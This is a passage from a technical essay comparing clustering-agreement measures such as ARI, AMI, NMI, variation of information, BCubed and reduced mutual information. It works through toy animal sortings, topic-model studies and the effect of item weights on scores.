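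A measure has a constant baseline if random groupings get the same average score whatever the sizes of their groups. Gösgens and colleagues consider this as important as monotonicity, because without it a model can raise its score just by making its groups larger or smaller. The usual way to get a constant baseline is to adjust the scores, but *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) points out that adjusted scores are harder to interpret.

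The table also shows a disagreement about normalized mutual information (NMI). Nguyen and colleagues recommend dividing by the larger entropy because that version is a metric. Gösgens and colleagues advise against it because it isn't monotone, which they call a fatal problem. "Fatal" is too strong in this case. Suppose a model lumps the birds with the sea animals and splits the furry animals into two pairs. Merging the two pairs is a clear improvement. It raises NMI from 0.647 to 0.734 if we divide by the mean entropy, but leaves it at 0.579 if we divide by the larger one. So this version doesn't always rise after an improvement, but merging parts of one human category, or splitting a model category along human category boundaries, never lowers it. Its lack of a constant baseline is a better reason to avoid it.

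### Why a distance can't have a constant baseline

No measure based on counting pairs can at once be monotone, be a distance and have a constant baseline. Gösgens and colleagues announced this result in 2021, and *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) proves it for measures that compare two sets of yes-or-no labels. A partition labels every pair of items "together" or "apart", so the proof also applies to measures that compare partitions by counting pairs.

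Suppose that people put the dog with the horse and leave the other ten animals alone. Let m be the score for perfect agreement, and define three more scores:

- x, for a model that makes one pair, and it is the wrong one;
- y, for a model that makes the right pair and one wrong pair;
- z, for a model that makes two wrong pairs.

The twelve animals form 66 possible pairs. One random pair is the right one with probability 1/66, and two separate random pairs include the right one with probability 2/66. With a constant baseline, both kinds of random model have the same average score, so

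m + 65x = 2y + 64z.

The distance between the partition that pairs only the dog and the horse and the one that pairs only the robin and the finch is m − x. Going through the partition that has both pairs takes two steps, each of length m − y. By the triangle inequality, m − x ≤ 2(m − y), so 2y ≤ m + x. Substituting this into the equation gives x ≤ z. A model with two wrong pairs would then score at least as well as a model with only one of them, which breaks monotonicity.

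The theorem doesn't cover measures that aren't calculated from pair counts, such as AMI, but none of those in the table has all three properties either.

The correlation distance, the arccosine of the pair correlation, has a nearly constant baseline. Divided by π, it runs from 0 for identical partitions to 1, and random groupings average close to 0.5. Even with only twelve animals, shuffled versions of Model S average 0.4999. Model L scores 0.298, Model S 0.327 and Model X 0.399. The correlation distance is a better choice than VI for mapping how far many models are from each other and from people, unless the distances need to be in bits.

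### How often the choice changes the ranking

Gösgens and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by running eight clustering algorithms, with various settings, on 16 standard datasets with reference categories. They then compared the results in pairs, using each measure to judge which result was closer to the reference. ARI and VI disagreed in 37.6% of the 8,688 comparisons; two unrelated measures would disagree in about half. AMI and ARI disagreed in 17.3%, and ARI and the pair correlation in 8.3%.

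Some of the disagreement between the measures comes from the number of groups. On ten of the datasets, the researchers compared k-means clusterings with two groups and with twice as many groups as the reference. VI scored the two-group clustering better on nine of the ten, while NMI scored the one with more groups better on eight. A study that used only one of these measures could therefore reach a conclusion about granularity that was mostly due to the choice of measure.

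These comparisons don't show which measure is right. To find out, the researchers used a news aggregator that groups articles into events and lists the most important events for readers. They grouped about 1,000 volleyball articles by hand and used these groups to score two candidate algorithms. They then tried each algorithm on real users for a week and compared it with the existing one.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
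|---|---|---|
| AMI | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| Rand index | 0.9915 | 0.9901 |
| ARI | 0.600 | 0.621 |
| Pair correlation | 0.600 | 0.637 |
| Change in clicks on events | +0.75% | +2.7% |

AMI and the Rand index favoured the algorithm that users liked less. The researchers suggest that AMI gives small groups too much weight for this purpose. Of the 431 events in the hand-made grouping, 305 contained a single article. Readers looking at a list of major events would rarely notice a mistake in one of those.

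The test is good evidence that the choice of measure can affect a real decision, but it is poor evidence about which measure is best. It compared only one pair of algorithms, so a measure that ranked them at random would have had a 50% chance of being right. VI also ranked them correctly, and so did NMI by a margin of 0.0003, although neither has a constant baseline. The two algorithms also ran in different weeks.

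### Small groups and leftover groups

Gösgens and colleagues leave the balance between large and small groups to the user. Enrique Amigó and colleagues were more prescriptive in 2009, when they proposed four conditions for text clustering and tested them with human assessors. Two of the conditions closely resemble monotonicity. They require the score to improve when texts from different categories are separated and when texts from the same category are joined.

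Another condition is that one small mistake in a large group should change the score less than many small mistakes in small groups. Pair-counting measures don't meet this condition. Suppose people sort 13 items into one group of five and four groups of two. Taking one item out of the group of five separates four pairs of items, and so does splitting all four small groups, so the ARI is the same in both cases. VI is 0.278 bits in the first case and 0.615 bits in the second.

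The remaining condition concerns items that don't fit any group. Suppose a model has one group of four birds and another containing a hammer, a tulip, a violin and a loaf of bread, and it puts a tuna in one of them. Amigó and colleagues argue that a measure should penalize adding the tuna to the mixed group less, because that group was already disordered. VI, NMI, AMI and ARI give the same score either way, because they depend only on the sizes of the human and model groups and of their overlaps, which are the same in both cases.

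BCubed can make the distinction, and it was the only measure that Amigó and colleagues found to meet all four conditions. Its precision is calculated by taking, for each item, the share of its model group that comes from the same human group as the item, counting the item itself, and averaging these shares over all items. Recall is the same calculation with the two partitions swapped, and the BCubed score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Model S has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.667. Model L scores 0.800 and Model X 0.625.

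Gösgens and colleagues call the condition about leftovers subjective and leave it out of their list. It seems reasonable for categories, at least when a model labels a group "miscellaneous", because nobody would conclude that the items in such a group are of the same kind. Their more serious objection is that BCubed lacks a constant baseline. Randomly assigning the animals to three groups of four gives an average BCubed of 0.455, while putting them all in one group gives 0.500. BCubed is therefore safer as a second measure than as the only one.

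In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015), Romano and colleagues build a family of adjusted scores on the generalized entropies that also connect VI with the Mirkin metric. A parameter q selects the score, with AMI at q = 1 and ARI at q = 2. They recommend ARI when the reference has large groups of equal size, and AMI when its groups are uneven and some are small. Outsiders can easily outnumber the members of a small group, so a good match has to be precise, and AMI rewards precision more than ARI does. When the groups are large and equal, rewarding precision tends to favour models that split them.

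Gösgens and colleagues agree about the direction of this effect, but they would always replace ARI with the pair correlation. Their objections to ARI hardly matter when several models sort the same items, so in that case it is reasonable to keep ARI because it is familiar.

Using AMI for small groups, as advised, does not ensure that a model missing a rare category scores lower. Of the two models that sorted 1,000 chatbot requests, the one with no weapons category has the higher ARI, 0.92 to 0.85. Its AMI is also higher, 0.87 to 0.80. With the maximum as AMI's denominator, both models score 0.80. A rare category that matters therefore still needs a separate score, like the one Warrens and van der Hoef recommend.

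### When the group sizes are known

A constant baseline doesn't matter if the group sizes are all known in advance, because no model can then raise its score by changing them. Knowing only the number of groups isn't enough. Gösgens and colleagues randomly divided the news articles into 32 groups, one large and 31 small, and varied the size of the small ones. The average scores on the biased measures changed considerably. Setting the number of groups (K) in k-means, as Shani and colleagues did, therefore doesn't remove the need for a constant baseline.

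Gösgens and colleagues knew of no practical application where all the cluster sizes are known, but puzzles can provide one. For *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues collected 618 "connecting walls" from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Each wall has 16 words that contestants must sort into four groups of four. Only one solution is correct, and the setters include words that seem to belong to more than one group.

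If every answer obeys the four-by-four rule, most of the choice between measures disappears. ARI, the Rand index and the pair correlation all rise in step with the number of correct pairs, so they rank the answers identically. The same is true of VI, NMI and AMI, which depend only on the mutual information. But the two families can still disagree with each other. Consider two answers to the same wall:

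| Answer | Correct pairs | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group exactly right, the other twelve words badly mixed | 9 of 24 | 0.219 | 0.438 |
| No group right, but every word has one correct partner | 8 of 24 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

A contestant would prefer the first answer because it contains a solved group, so ARI suits the game better. NMI would be a reasonable choice for finding out whether a model had noticed any of the connections, since the second answer contains some information about every word.

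### Do the scores predict usefulness?

Most of the evidence on whether agreement with human categories makes a system more useful comes from work on topic models. A topic model sorts documents by theme, and researchers often compare its topics with human-assigned categories. Besides ARI and NMI, they usually report purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common human category in their topic. The "every item alone" partition has perfect purity, so many studies instead use P1, the harmonic mean of purity and the same score with the partitions swapped. Model L has a P1 of 0.800, Model X 0.750 and Model S 0.667.

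Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, argued for this kind of comparison because the usual automatic test, which checks whether a topic's words often occur together, had proved a poor guide to human judgment. They compared five topic models that are now mostly of historical interest. With 200 topics and Wikipedia articles in 279 human categories, a model built on pretrained text embeddings scored highest on ARI, the classic method LDA scored highest on NMI, and a neural variant of LDA scored highest on P1. The margins were only 0.01 or 0.02, so these results are better read as a tie than as a disagreement between the measures.

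*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to propose topics and GPT-3.5 to assign documents to them. For summaries of US congressional bills, the first list had 79 topics. Merging near-duplicates and removing rare topics left 24. Three annotators, one of them an author, tried to match each topic to a human category. The share of misaligned topics fell from 70.1% before this refinement to 31.9% after it, mainly because fewer topics were too broad or too narrow. P1 stayed at 0.57, while ARI fell from 0.42 to 0.40 and NMI from 0.52 to 0.49.

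The annotators gave every topic equal weight, while the scores are calculated over documents, so a rare topic has little effect on them. Someone who wants a readable list of topics should rely on the annotators here, and someone who wants to count documents by topic should rely on the scores.

Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, gave each of 120 people one of four tools for exploring a collection of documents and measured what they learned. LDA describes its topics with lists of keywords. TopicGPT and LLooM use a language model to find and describe topics. In BASS, the researchers' own tool, users revise topics that a language model suggests. Participants answered questions about the collection before and after using their tool, and other people compared the answers in pairs. The table shows the results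 for congressional bills, along with a version of TopicGPT that runs on a small model and wasn't part of the user study.

| Tool | Topics | Purity | ARI | NMI | Preference for users' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 46 on average | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 | Highest |
| LDA | 65 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.47 | Lowest |
| TopicGPT | 73 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.42 | In between |
| LLooM | 44 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 | In between |
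| TopicGPT with Mistral 7B | 317 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.13 | Not tested |

The small-model version has the highest purity, probably because it made 317 topics, but the lowest ARI and NMI. The tool whose users gave the best answers has the highest ARI and NMI. But LDA scores higher than TopicGPT and LLooM on all three measures, even though the judges liked its users' answers least.

The second collection consisted of science-fiction summaries written by a language model. LDA scored highest on purity, BASS scored highest on NMI, and the two tied on ARI, while the judges again preferred the answers of BASS users. But BASS's purity of 0.28 and NMI of 0.69 are hard to reconcile, so at least one is probably wrong. With 16 themes, a purity of 0.28 limits NMI to about 0.70, and NMI could get that high only with far fewer topics than the 53 that BASS users made on average.

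An automatic comparison of the answers with reference answers found no significant difference between the tools on the bills. The judges' preferences may also have had little to do with how the tools sorted the documents. LDA's users had to interpret lists of keywords, while users of the other tools had readable descriptions, which some copied word for word into their answers. A fair test of the measures would keep the labels and interface the same and change only the partition. None of these studies did that, so we don't know how much a higher ARI or AMI helps a user.

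More recent work reports the same scores but doesn't test the topics with people. In October 2026, Raffel, Chen and colleagues, in *TopicMerge*, reported an ARI of 0.71 and an NMI of up to 0.74 on Wikipedia articles, the best of the ten methods they compared. TopicGPT and another method did slightly better on P1, with 0.74 against 0.73. On the congressional bills, TopicMerge's ARI of 0.42 and NMI of 0.53 are almost the same as those of TopicGPT's first list in 2023. TopicMerge needs over 92% fewer language-model calls than methods that process each document, a clear practical gain. But without a user study, the scores don't show whether its topics are more useful.

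### A short decision procedure

For a comparison between people and a model, we suggest the following steps:

1. Check whether the task fixes every group size. If it does, use ARI when complete groups matter most and NMI when partial matches should count.
2. If the sizes can vary, use a measure with a constant baseline. Choose ARI or the pair correlation when the human groups are large and similar in size, and AMI with the mean as its denominator when they are uneven.
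3. If the analysis needs distances between several models, use the correlation distance. Use VI if the result has to be in bits or you need to trace it to particular categories, and report H(A) with it.
4. Give any category that is small but important a score of its own.
5. Calculate one measure from the other family as well. If the two rank the models differently, look at the overlap tables before choosing a winner.
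6. If the partition is for people to use, let some of them try it with each model's groups, keeping the labels and the interface the same.

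## Telling a difference in granularity from a conflict

A model that groups bats with birds contradicts people's categories, while a model that divides birds into songbirds and raptors only makes finer distinctions. A single symmetric score can rate these two kinds of difference almost the same. Model S, which only subdivides human categories, has an adjusted mutual information (AMI) of 0.59. A model that made the same three groups as people but swapped the bat and the penguin would have an AMI of 0.57, even though its groups cut across the human ones.

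Symmetric scores also can't tell splitting from lumping, because they stay the same when the two partitions are swapped.

Reading the two conditional entropies in variation of information (VI) separately solves most of this problem. H(A|B) measures the human distinctions the model loses by lumping, and H(B|A) measures the distinctions the model adds by splitting.

| Sorting | Added by splitting, H(B\|A) | Lost by lumping, H(A\|B) | VI in bits |
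|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Model L | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Model X | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.623 |
| Bat and penguin swapped | 0.541 | 0.541 | 1.082 |
| Birds lumped with sea animals, furry animals split into pairs | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

If either conditional entropy is zero, one partition refines the other, so they don't conflict. But two positive values don't prove a conflict. The model in the last row merges human categories in one place and splits them in another, and each difference on its own is only one of granularity.

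### Finding the conflicts

A non-empty cell in the overlap table shows a conflict exactly when its row and its column each contain another non-empty cell, because the human group and the model group then overlap without either containing the other. All of Model X's non-empty cells show conflicts. Swapping the bat and the penguin produces four conflicting cells, which hold eight animals in total, and the model in the last row has none.

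One stray item can put two whole groups in conflict, so it also helps to measure the size of the conflict. Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, faced the same problem when comparing how people divided photographs into regions. They wanted to penalize differences in how two people saw a scene, but not differences in how finely they divided it.

Their method calculates two errors for each animal. One is the share of the animal's model group that people put elsewhere, and the other is the share of its human group that the model put elsewhere. If either error is zero, one of the two groups contains the other. The local consistency error is the average of each animal's smaller error. The global consistency error averages each kind of error over all the animals and takes the smaller average, so it tolerates refinement in only one direction.

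Models S and L score zero on both measures, and Model X scores 0.375 on both. The model that lumps birds with sea animals and splits the furry animals has a local error of zero and a global error of 0.167.

Martin and colleagues tested the measures on 150 segmentations of 50 photographs by ten people. The number of regions in a single photograph could vary tenfold from person to person, yet the average local error between two people's segmentations of the same photograph was only 0.07, compared with about 0.30 for different photographs. (The paper's caption appears to swap the local and global averages for different photographs, since the local error can't exceed the global error.) Most of the variation between people was therefore in granularity, and a comparison with a model should not treat that variation as disagreement about what is in the picture.

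Both measures give a perfect score even to a single region covering the whole photograph, or to a separate region for every pixel. When the researchers tested an algorithm, they therefore matched its number of regions to the number people had used. If three people had divided a photograph into 4, 9 and 13 regions, the algorithm had to produce versions with 4, 9 and 13 too. Its average local error against people was 0.22, about three times the error between people.

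### Homogeneity, completeness and the V-measure

The conditional entropies are in bits, so their possible size depends on the partitions. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, rescale them to run from 0 to 1:

homogeneity = 1 − H(A|B) / H(A)

completeness = 1 − H(B|A) / H(B).

Homogeneity is 1 if every model group lies inside one human group, and completeness is 1 if every human group lies inside one model group. Model S has a homogeneity of 1 and a completeness of 0.613. Model L has a homogeneity of 0.579 and a completeness of 1. Model X scores 0.488 on both.

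The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity, I(A;B)/H(A), and completeness, I(A;B)/H(B), which simplifies to 2I(A;B)/(H(A) + H(B)). This is normalized mutual information (NMI) with the mean entropy as its denominator. According to the scikit-learn documentation, *v_measure_score* gives the same result as the library's NMI function with this denominator. Reporting both scores therefore gives no more evidence of agreement than reporting either one.

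Setting the parameter β above 1 gives completeness more weight than homogeneity, and setting it below 1 does the reverse. If splitting matters little for a task, β could be set to 0.2, in which case Model S scores 0.905, Model L 0.623 and Model X 0.488. But "every animal alone" scores 0.826, so a low β needs a separate safeguard against groups that are too small.

The gap between homogeneity and completeness is easy to misread. Dividing one formula by the other gives

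homogeneity / completeness = H(B) / H(A),

as long as the partitions share some information. Homogeneity is therefore higher whenever the model's partition has more entropy than the human one, even if its extra boundaries cut across human categories.

*TaxoBench* (2026) compares language models' taxonomies with those experts made for survey articles. Homogeneity was higher than completeness for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 86.8% against 65.0%, which suggests that its partitions had about a third more entropy than the experts'. The benchmark reasonably concludes that most models divide topics too finely, but the gap alone doesn't show that their divisions follow the experts' boundaries.

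A further experiment helps to separate a difference in granularity from a conflict. On 15 surveys, *TaxoBench* made the older GPT-5 use the same number of categories as the experts. Its adjusted Rand index (ARI) rose from 0.13 to 0.21, and its homogeneity fell from 74% to 63%. The number of categories accounted for some of the disagreement, but most of it had other causes, because the ARI was still only 0.21 when the numbers of categories matched.

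### The same comparison with pairs

The two halves of VI and two indices that Wallace proposed in 1983 already allowed separate analyses of homogeneity and completeness, although Rosenberg and Hirschberg say that no measure other than their own does. As Warrens and van der Hoef explain, each Wallace index is the share of pairs grouped together in one partition that are also together in the other, with one index for each direction.

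| Sorting | Homogeneity | Share of model pairs that people also join | Completeness | Share of human pairs that the model also joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.613 | 0.333 |
| Model L | 0.579 | 0.529 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model X | 0.488 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 0.273 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Every animal alone | 1.000 | undefined | 0.442 | 0 |

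The pair shares are easier to explain to someone outside the field. For example, people also group together 53% of the pairs of animals that Model L groups together. But large categories dominate the pair shares, as they do the ARI.

Adjusting the shares for chance gives the one-way scores whose harmonic mean is the ARI. *Adjusted Wallace coefficient as a measure of congruence between typing methods* (2011) provides confidence intervals for these scores and uses them to compare ways of classifying bacteria. Such intervals would also be useful for human sorting studies, which rarely have many items.

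### Why very fine partitions look free of conflict

Putting every animal in its own group also gives an H(A|B) of zero and perfect homogeneity, but only because no group contains two animals. Such partitions occur in practice. *Clustering assessment in weighted networks* points out that some algorithms put each item in its own group when they fail to find any structure.

Less extreme partitions benefit too. Randomly dividing the twelve animals into pairs gives an average homogeneity of 0.54, close to Model L's 0.579, even though random pairing uses no knowledge of animals.

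The chance-adjusted pair share doesn't remove this problem. If a model groups the dog with the horse and puts each of the other ten animals in its own category, people agree with the only pair it makes. Its adjusted share in that direction is therefore 1, based on a single pair. In the other direction the share is only 0.04, so a high share in one direction means little without the share in the other.

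### Counting the cost of the overlap table

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace the problem to the fact that ordinary mutual information leaves out the information in the overlap table, which lists how many animals from each human group are in each model group. Suppose we want to send the human partition to someone who already has the model's. We could first send the overlap table, then whatever else the receiver needs to work out which animals those are.

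Ordinary mutual information counts only the bits needed to send the human partition once the receiver has the model's groups and the table of overlaps between the two partitions. If the model puts every animal in its own group, this takes no bits, because the table already gives each animal's human group. But sending the table then takes as many bits as sending the human partition directly, so knowing the model's groups doesn't help. Reduced mutual information also counts the bits needed to send the table, and in this case it is zero.

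The cost depends on how we encode the table. Jerdee and colleagues use a code with an adjustable parameter, α. For a model group with bⱼ items and K human groups, its column of the table costs

log C(bⱼ + Kα − 1, Kα − 1) − Σᵢ log C(nᵢⱼ + α − 1, α − 1).

The code uses the value of α that gives the whole table the shortest encoding. A small α suits tables where most of each column is in one cell, and a large α suits evenly spread columns. With α fixed at 1, the formula becomes log C(bⱼ + K − 1, K − 1), the penalty Dom proposed in 2001. Rosenberg and Hirschberg objected that Dom's measure doesn't evaluate completeness explicitly, which is a fair reason to keep reporting the two directions as well.

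If the receiver doesn't have Model S's partition, sending the human partition takes one choice among three groups for each animal, or 12 × 1.585 = 19.02 bits. (Sending the number of groups takes the same number of bits with or without the model's partition, so it cancels.) If the receiver has Model S's partition, we only need to name the human group that contains each of its six pairs, which takes 6 × 1.585 = 9.51 bits and saves 9.51 bits. A perfect copy of the human partition needs only three such choices and saves 14.26 bits, so Model S gets 9.51/14.26 = 0.667 of the possible saving.

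| Sorting | Homogeneity | AMI, mean | Reduced mutual information as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 1.000 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Model L | 0.579 | 0.695 | 0.324 |
| Model X | 0.488 | 0.350 | 0.091 |
| Bat and penguin swapped | 0.659 | 0.567 | 0.280 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every animal alone | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

The reduced score clearly separates Model S from the model that swaps the bat and the penguin, although their AMIs are almost equal. It also puts Model S well ahead of Model L.

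The measure's penalty for splitting shrinks as the groups get larger. With 120 animals sorted in the same proportions, Model S would score 0.974, because naming the human group for each of six model groups takes little information compared with naming it for each of 120 animals. Scores from studies of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

Random pairings of the twelve animals average 0.016 on this measure, so Jerdee and colleagues' statement that it averages zero for unrelated partitions is only approximately true for small sets. *Clustering assessment in weighted networks* describes an earlier version that subtracts (1/n) log Ω from the mutual information, where Ω is the number of possible tables with the same row and column totals. With so few items, combining this correction with the usual entropy formula gives "every animal alone" 0.33 bits instead of zero. An exact formula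 based on factorials avoids the error.

### Dividing by the reference alone

The last column of the table divides by the score of a perfect copy of the human partition, so the denominator doesn't depend on the model. Jerdee and colleagues argue that this is the only way to give a perfect match a score of 1 and always rank models in the same order as the undivided measure. Symmetric denominators include the model's entropy, so they can reverse a ranking. For example, "every animal alone" has more mutual information with the human partition than Model L, but a lower NMI.

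The reversal is desirable in that example. Dividing ordinary mutual information by H(A) alone gives homogeneity, which would score "every animal alone" as highly as a perfect copy. Dividing by H(A) alone is therefore a good idea only after correcting the mutual information.

Jerdee and colleagues found the same thing when they tested six measures on community detection, which divides a network into closely connected groups. They generated networks of 200 to 51,200 points with known groups and varied how many links crossed group boundaries. The measures were ordinary, adjusted and reduced mutual information, each in a symmetrically normalized and a one-sidedly normalized version.

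The InfoMap algorithm scored best on all six measures when the network was fairly large and its groups were distinct. On harder networks, the measures ranked the algorithms differently. Ordinary NMI mostly favoured modularity maximization set to find many small groups. The one-sided reduced score favoured the standard version of modularity maximization, which found too few groups but came closer to the true number. With ordinary mutual information, one-sided division favoured the version that found too many groups even more strongly than symmetric division did.

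When the groups were so faint that every algorithm should have failed, most of the measures fell below zero, but ordinary NMI still gave a high score to the version with many small groups. This is strong evidence against ordinary NMI. The case for preferring reduced mutual information to adjusted mutual information (AMI) is weaker, because the two gave fairly similar results. Jerdee and colleagues prefer the reduced score mainly on theoretical grounds. The AMI correction averages over shuffled partitions, whose contingency tables are much more even than those of similar partitions, so it can misestimate the information needed to encode a realistic table.

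The reduced score is a sensible addition to AMI when comparing a model with a human reference, especially if splitting is relatively harmless. AMI is still easier to calculate and to compare with published results.

### When neither side is the reference

One-sided scores make less sense when neither partition is the standard for the other, as in a comparison of two models or of people from two countries, because choosing either one as the denominator would be arbitrary. Many methods for mapping similarities also need the distance to be the same in both directions. Jerdee and colleagues accept that a symmetric measure may be better in these cases.

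But the relationship between two partitions can be asymmetric even if neither is the standard. Jerdee and colleagues give the example of labelling people by city or by country, where the city determines the country but not the reverse. They also compare nine groups of three items with the three groups of nine formed by merging them. The ordinary mutual information equals the coarse partition's entropy but is only half of the fine partition's, and a symmetric score doesn't show this difference.

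Researchers can combine the two approaches by using a symmetric distance for the map and reporting both conditional entropies for any pair of partitions they discuss. Swapping A and B only swaps the two entropies, so nobody has to decide which partition is right.

### Matching the granularity

Another way to separate granularity from conflict is to make the partitions equally fine and see what disagreement remains. If a clustering algorithm produced the model's groups, we can compare its results with the human categories at several values of K, the number of groups. When each model partition refines the one before it, H(A|B) cannot increase as K rises, and H(B|A) cannot decrease.

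For example, one series could start with all the animals in one group, then pass through Model L's two groups, the three human groups and Model S's six pairs, and end with every animal alone. Both conditional entropies are zero at K = 3, so the model's groups match the human categories at that level. No nested series that includes Model X's partition can also include the human one, because neither partition refines the other. Reporting the whole series also avoids setting K to the human number, which hides differences in granularity. K-means doesn't produce nested partitions, so its curves may be less regular.

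If the human categories have several levels, we can compare the model with each of them. An example from Warrens and van der Hoef shows how much the choice of level can matter. They compare eight known classes of 336 bacterial proteins with four k-means clusters. The clusters keep together 88% of the protein pairs that share a class, but only 75% of the pairs within a cluster share a class, and the ARI is 0.73.

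Four of the eight classes are kinds of inner-membrane protein and two are kinds of outer-membrane protein. Merging each group into a single class leaves four classes, and 310 of the 336 proteins then fit a one-to-one match between classes and clusters. The share of same-cluster protein pairs that are also in the same class rises to 89%, and the ARI rises to 0.82. Most of the pairs that seemed wrongly joined therefore reflected a difference in granularity. The remaining 26 proteins are better candidates for real conflicts.

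*TaxoBench* also compared expert and model taxonomies at the same depth. The experts' taxonomies had 4.86 levels on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.99 to 3.97. Reducing each expert taxonomy to the model's depth raised the models' scores to between 32% and 42%. It also widened the gap between the best and worst models from 1.9 to 9.5 percentage points, so the mismatch in depth had obscured differences between models. People still did better than the models on all ten surveys that allowed a direct comparison, by an average of 13 points.

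If the human categories have only one level, we can merge the model's groups instead. We assign each model group to the human category that contains most of its items, and any item left in the wrong category is evidence of lumping or conflict. Merging turns Model S's partition into the human one but leaves Model X with three misplaced animals.

Merging uses the human answers, so without a safeguard it would turn even "every animal alone" into a perfect copy of the human partition. A simple remedy is to predict each animal's human group from the other members of its model group. This gives 12 correct predictions for Model S and 9 for Model X, but none for "every animal alone", because no animal shares a group with another. For Model L, only the four sea animals are predicted correctly, because leaving out a furry animal makes birds the majority in the large group, and leaving out a bird makes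 furry animals the majority.

### Themes and subthemes

Markelius and colleagues analysed interview remarks from 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant designed to support them. Moving from themes to subthemes on both sides barely changed the AMI, which fell from 0.231 to 0.225.

These two values don't show whether granularity caused the disagreement, because each compares the researcher's and the model's categories at the same level. If the model's themes differed only in being broader, H(A|B) should be low when the researcher's themes are compared with the model's subthemes. The published results don't include this comparison.

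The overlap table rules out the harmless explanation that the model only split the researcher's themes more finely. The researcher's "Power dynamics" theme is spread over three of the model's five themes. If those three contained nothing else, the researcher's other four themes would have to share the remaining two, so the model would have merged some of them. Otherwise, the model's themes cut across the researcher's.

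The study's labels for individual remarks also include an example of lumping. One student worried that robots might have biased views, and named sexism, racism and ableism. The researcher labelled the remark "Concern over ableism and other biases", while the model labelled it "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Markelius and colleagues object that the model's label turns a harm specific to disabled people into a general one. Someone searching the model's labels for ableism would miss the remark.

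An automatic comparison of wording would have missed this, because the two labels had a similarity of 0.639, the highest of any pair in the study. However, the closer reading covered only six remarks, and one researcher rated the labels of one model, so it shows that such losses can happen but not how often.

### Which direction matters for which use

When a system has to follow people's rules, lumping is usually more serious than splitting, because no list of the model's groups can restore a distinction missing from those groups. Splitting only means that a rule has to cover more groups. H(A|B) therefore matters most for this use, since it rises with lumping and also with conflicts like Model X's, which are harmful here too. Group sizes also need checking, because a low H(A|B) is meaningless if the model's groups are too small.

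Splitting can cause problems. If a system learns a rule from examples of robins and finches, it may not apply the rule to eagles and penguins when they are in a separate group. Splitting also matters when people have to use the model's categories directly, as in a website menu. H(B|A) is the more relevant value in these cases.

Even in the right direction, conditional entropy can hide the loss of a rare category. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot requests, one model has no weapons category and the other swaps some coding and writing requests, yet H(A|B) is 0.24 bits for both. The first model puts weapons requests in groups where they make up only 4% of each group, while the second gives them their own group. A rule against helping with weapons could therefore use the second model's groups as they are, but not the first's.

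## How data weights change the distance, and when different categories are at distance zero

The two models that sorted 1,000 chatbot requests tie on H(A|B), at 0.24 bits, only because every request counts equally. If the three human categories have equal weight regardless of size, H(A|B) rises to 0.92 bits for the model with no weapons category and falls to 0.17 bits for the other. The sortings stay the same, so the scores change only because of the data weights, which are the probabilities assigned to the items when calculating a score.

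### Probabilities in place of counts

Give each item x a probability p(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each cell of the overlap table then holds pᵢⱼ, the total probability of the items in human group i and model group j, where it used to hold a count. With pᵢ for the row totals and qⱼ for the column totals,

H(A|B) = −Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ (pᵢⱼ / qⱼ).

H(B|A) has pᵢ in place of qⱼ. Variation of information (VI), mutual information and normalized mutual information (NMI) follow from the entropies as before.

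For the adjusted Rand index (ARI), Labatut (2013), in *Generalized Measures for the Evaluation of Community Detection Methods*, replaces the number of pairs in a group with the sum of p(x)p(y) over those pairs. In a large pool where no single item has much weight, this simplifies to

ARI = (T − PQ) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ),

where T = Σ pᵢⱼ², P = Σ pᵢ² and Q = Σ qⱼ².

Labatut points out that ordinary NMI implicitly gives each item a probability of 1/n, and that the weighted formulas reduce to the usual ones when all weights are equal. A researcher who doesn't set weights is therefore using equal ones. The choice of items also affects how much each category counts. If the list contains "eagle", "bald eagle" and "golden eagle" but only one entry for robins, eagles have three times the weight of robins. AI benchmarks have this problem when they include near-copies of a test item, and *Clone-Robust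 Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) looks for item weights that such copies can't distort.

Correcting for chance is harder with unequal weights. Shuffling keeps the number of items in each group but changes the group's total weight, so random groupings average only approximately zero on the weighted ARI. The exact formula for expected mutual information doesn't apply either, because it requires every item to be equally likely. *Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information* (2021) also uses a uniform probability over the items. For other weights, a researcher can estimate the expected value by shuffling the model's groups many times and averaging the weighted mutual information.

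### One model, two shares of harmful requests

Suppose people divide requests to a chatbot into harmless and harmful. A model labels half of the harmful requests as harmless and makes no other mistakes. If harmful requests have 1% of the weight, the three non-empty cells hold 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. If they have 50%, the cells hold 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

The table also includes a strict model, which flags every harmful request but also 1 in 100 harmless ones, and a model that labels everything harmless.

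| Model | Weight of harmful requests | VI in bits | ARI | NMI, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 0.055 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Strict | 1% | 0.100 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Everything harmless | 1% | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 50% | 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.081 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Everything harmless | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

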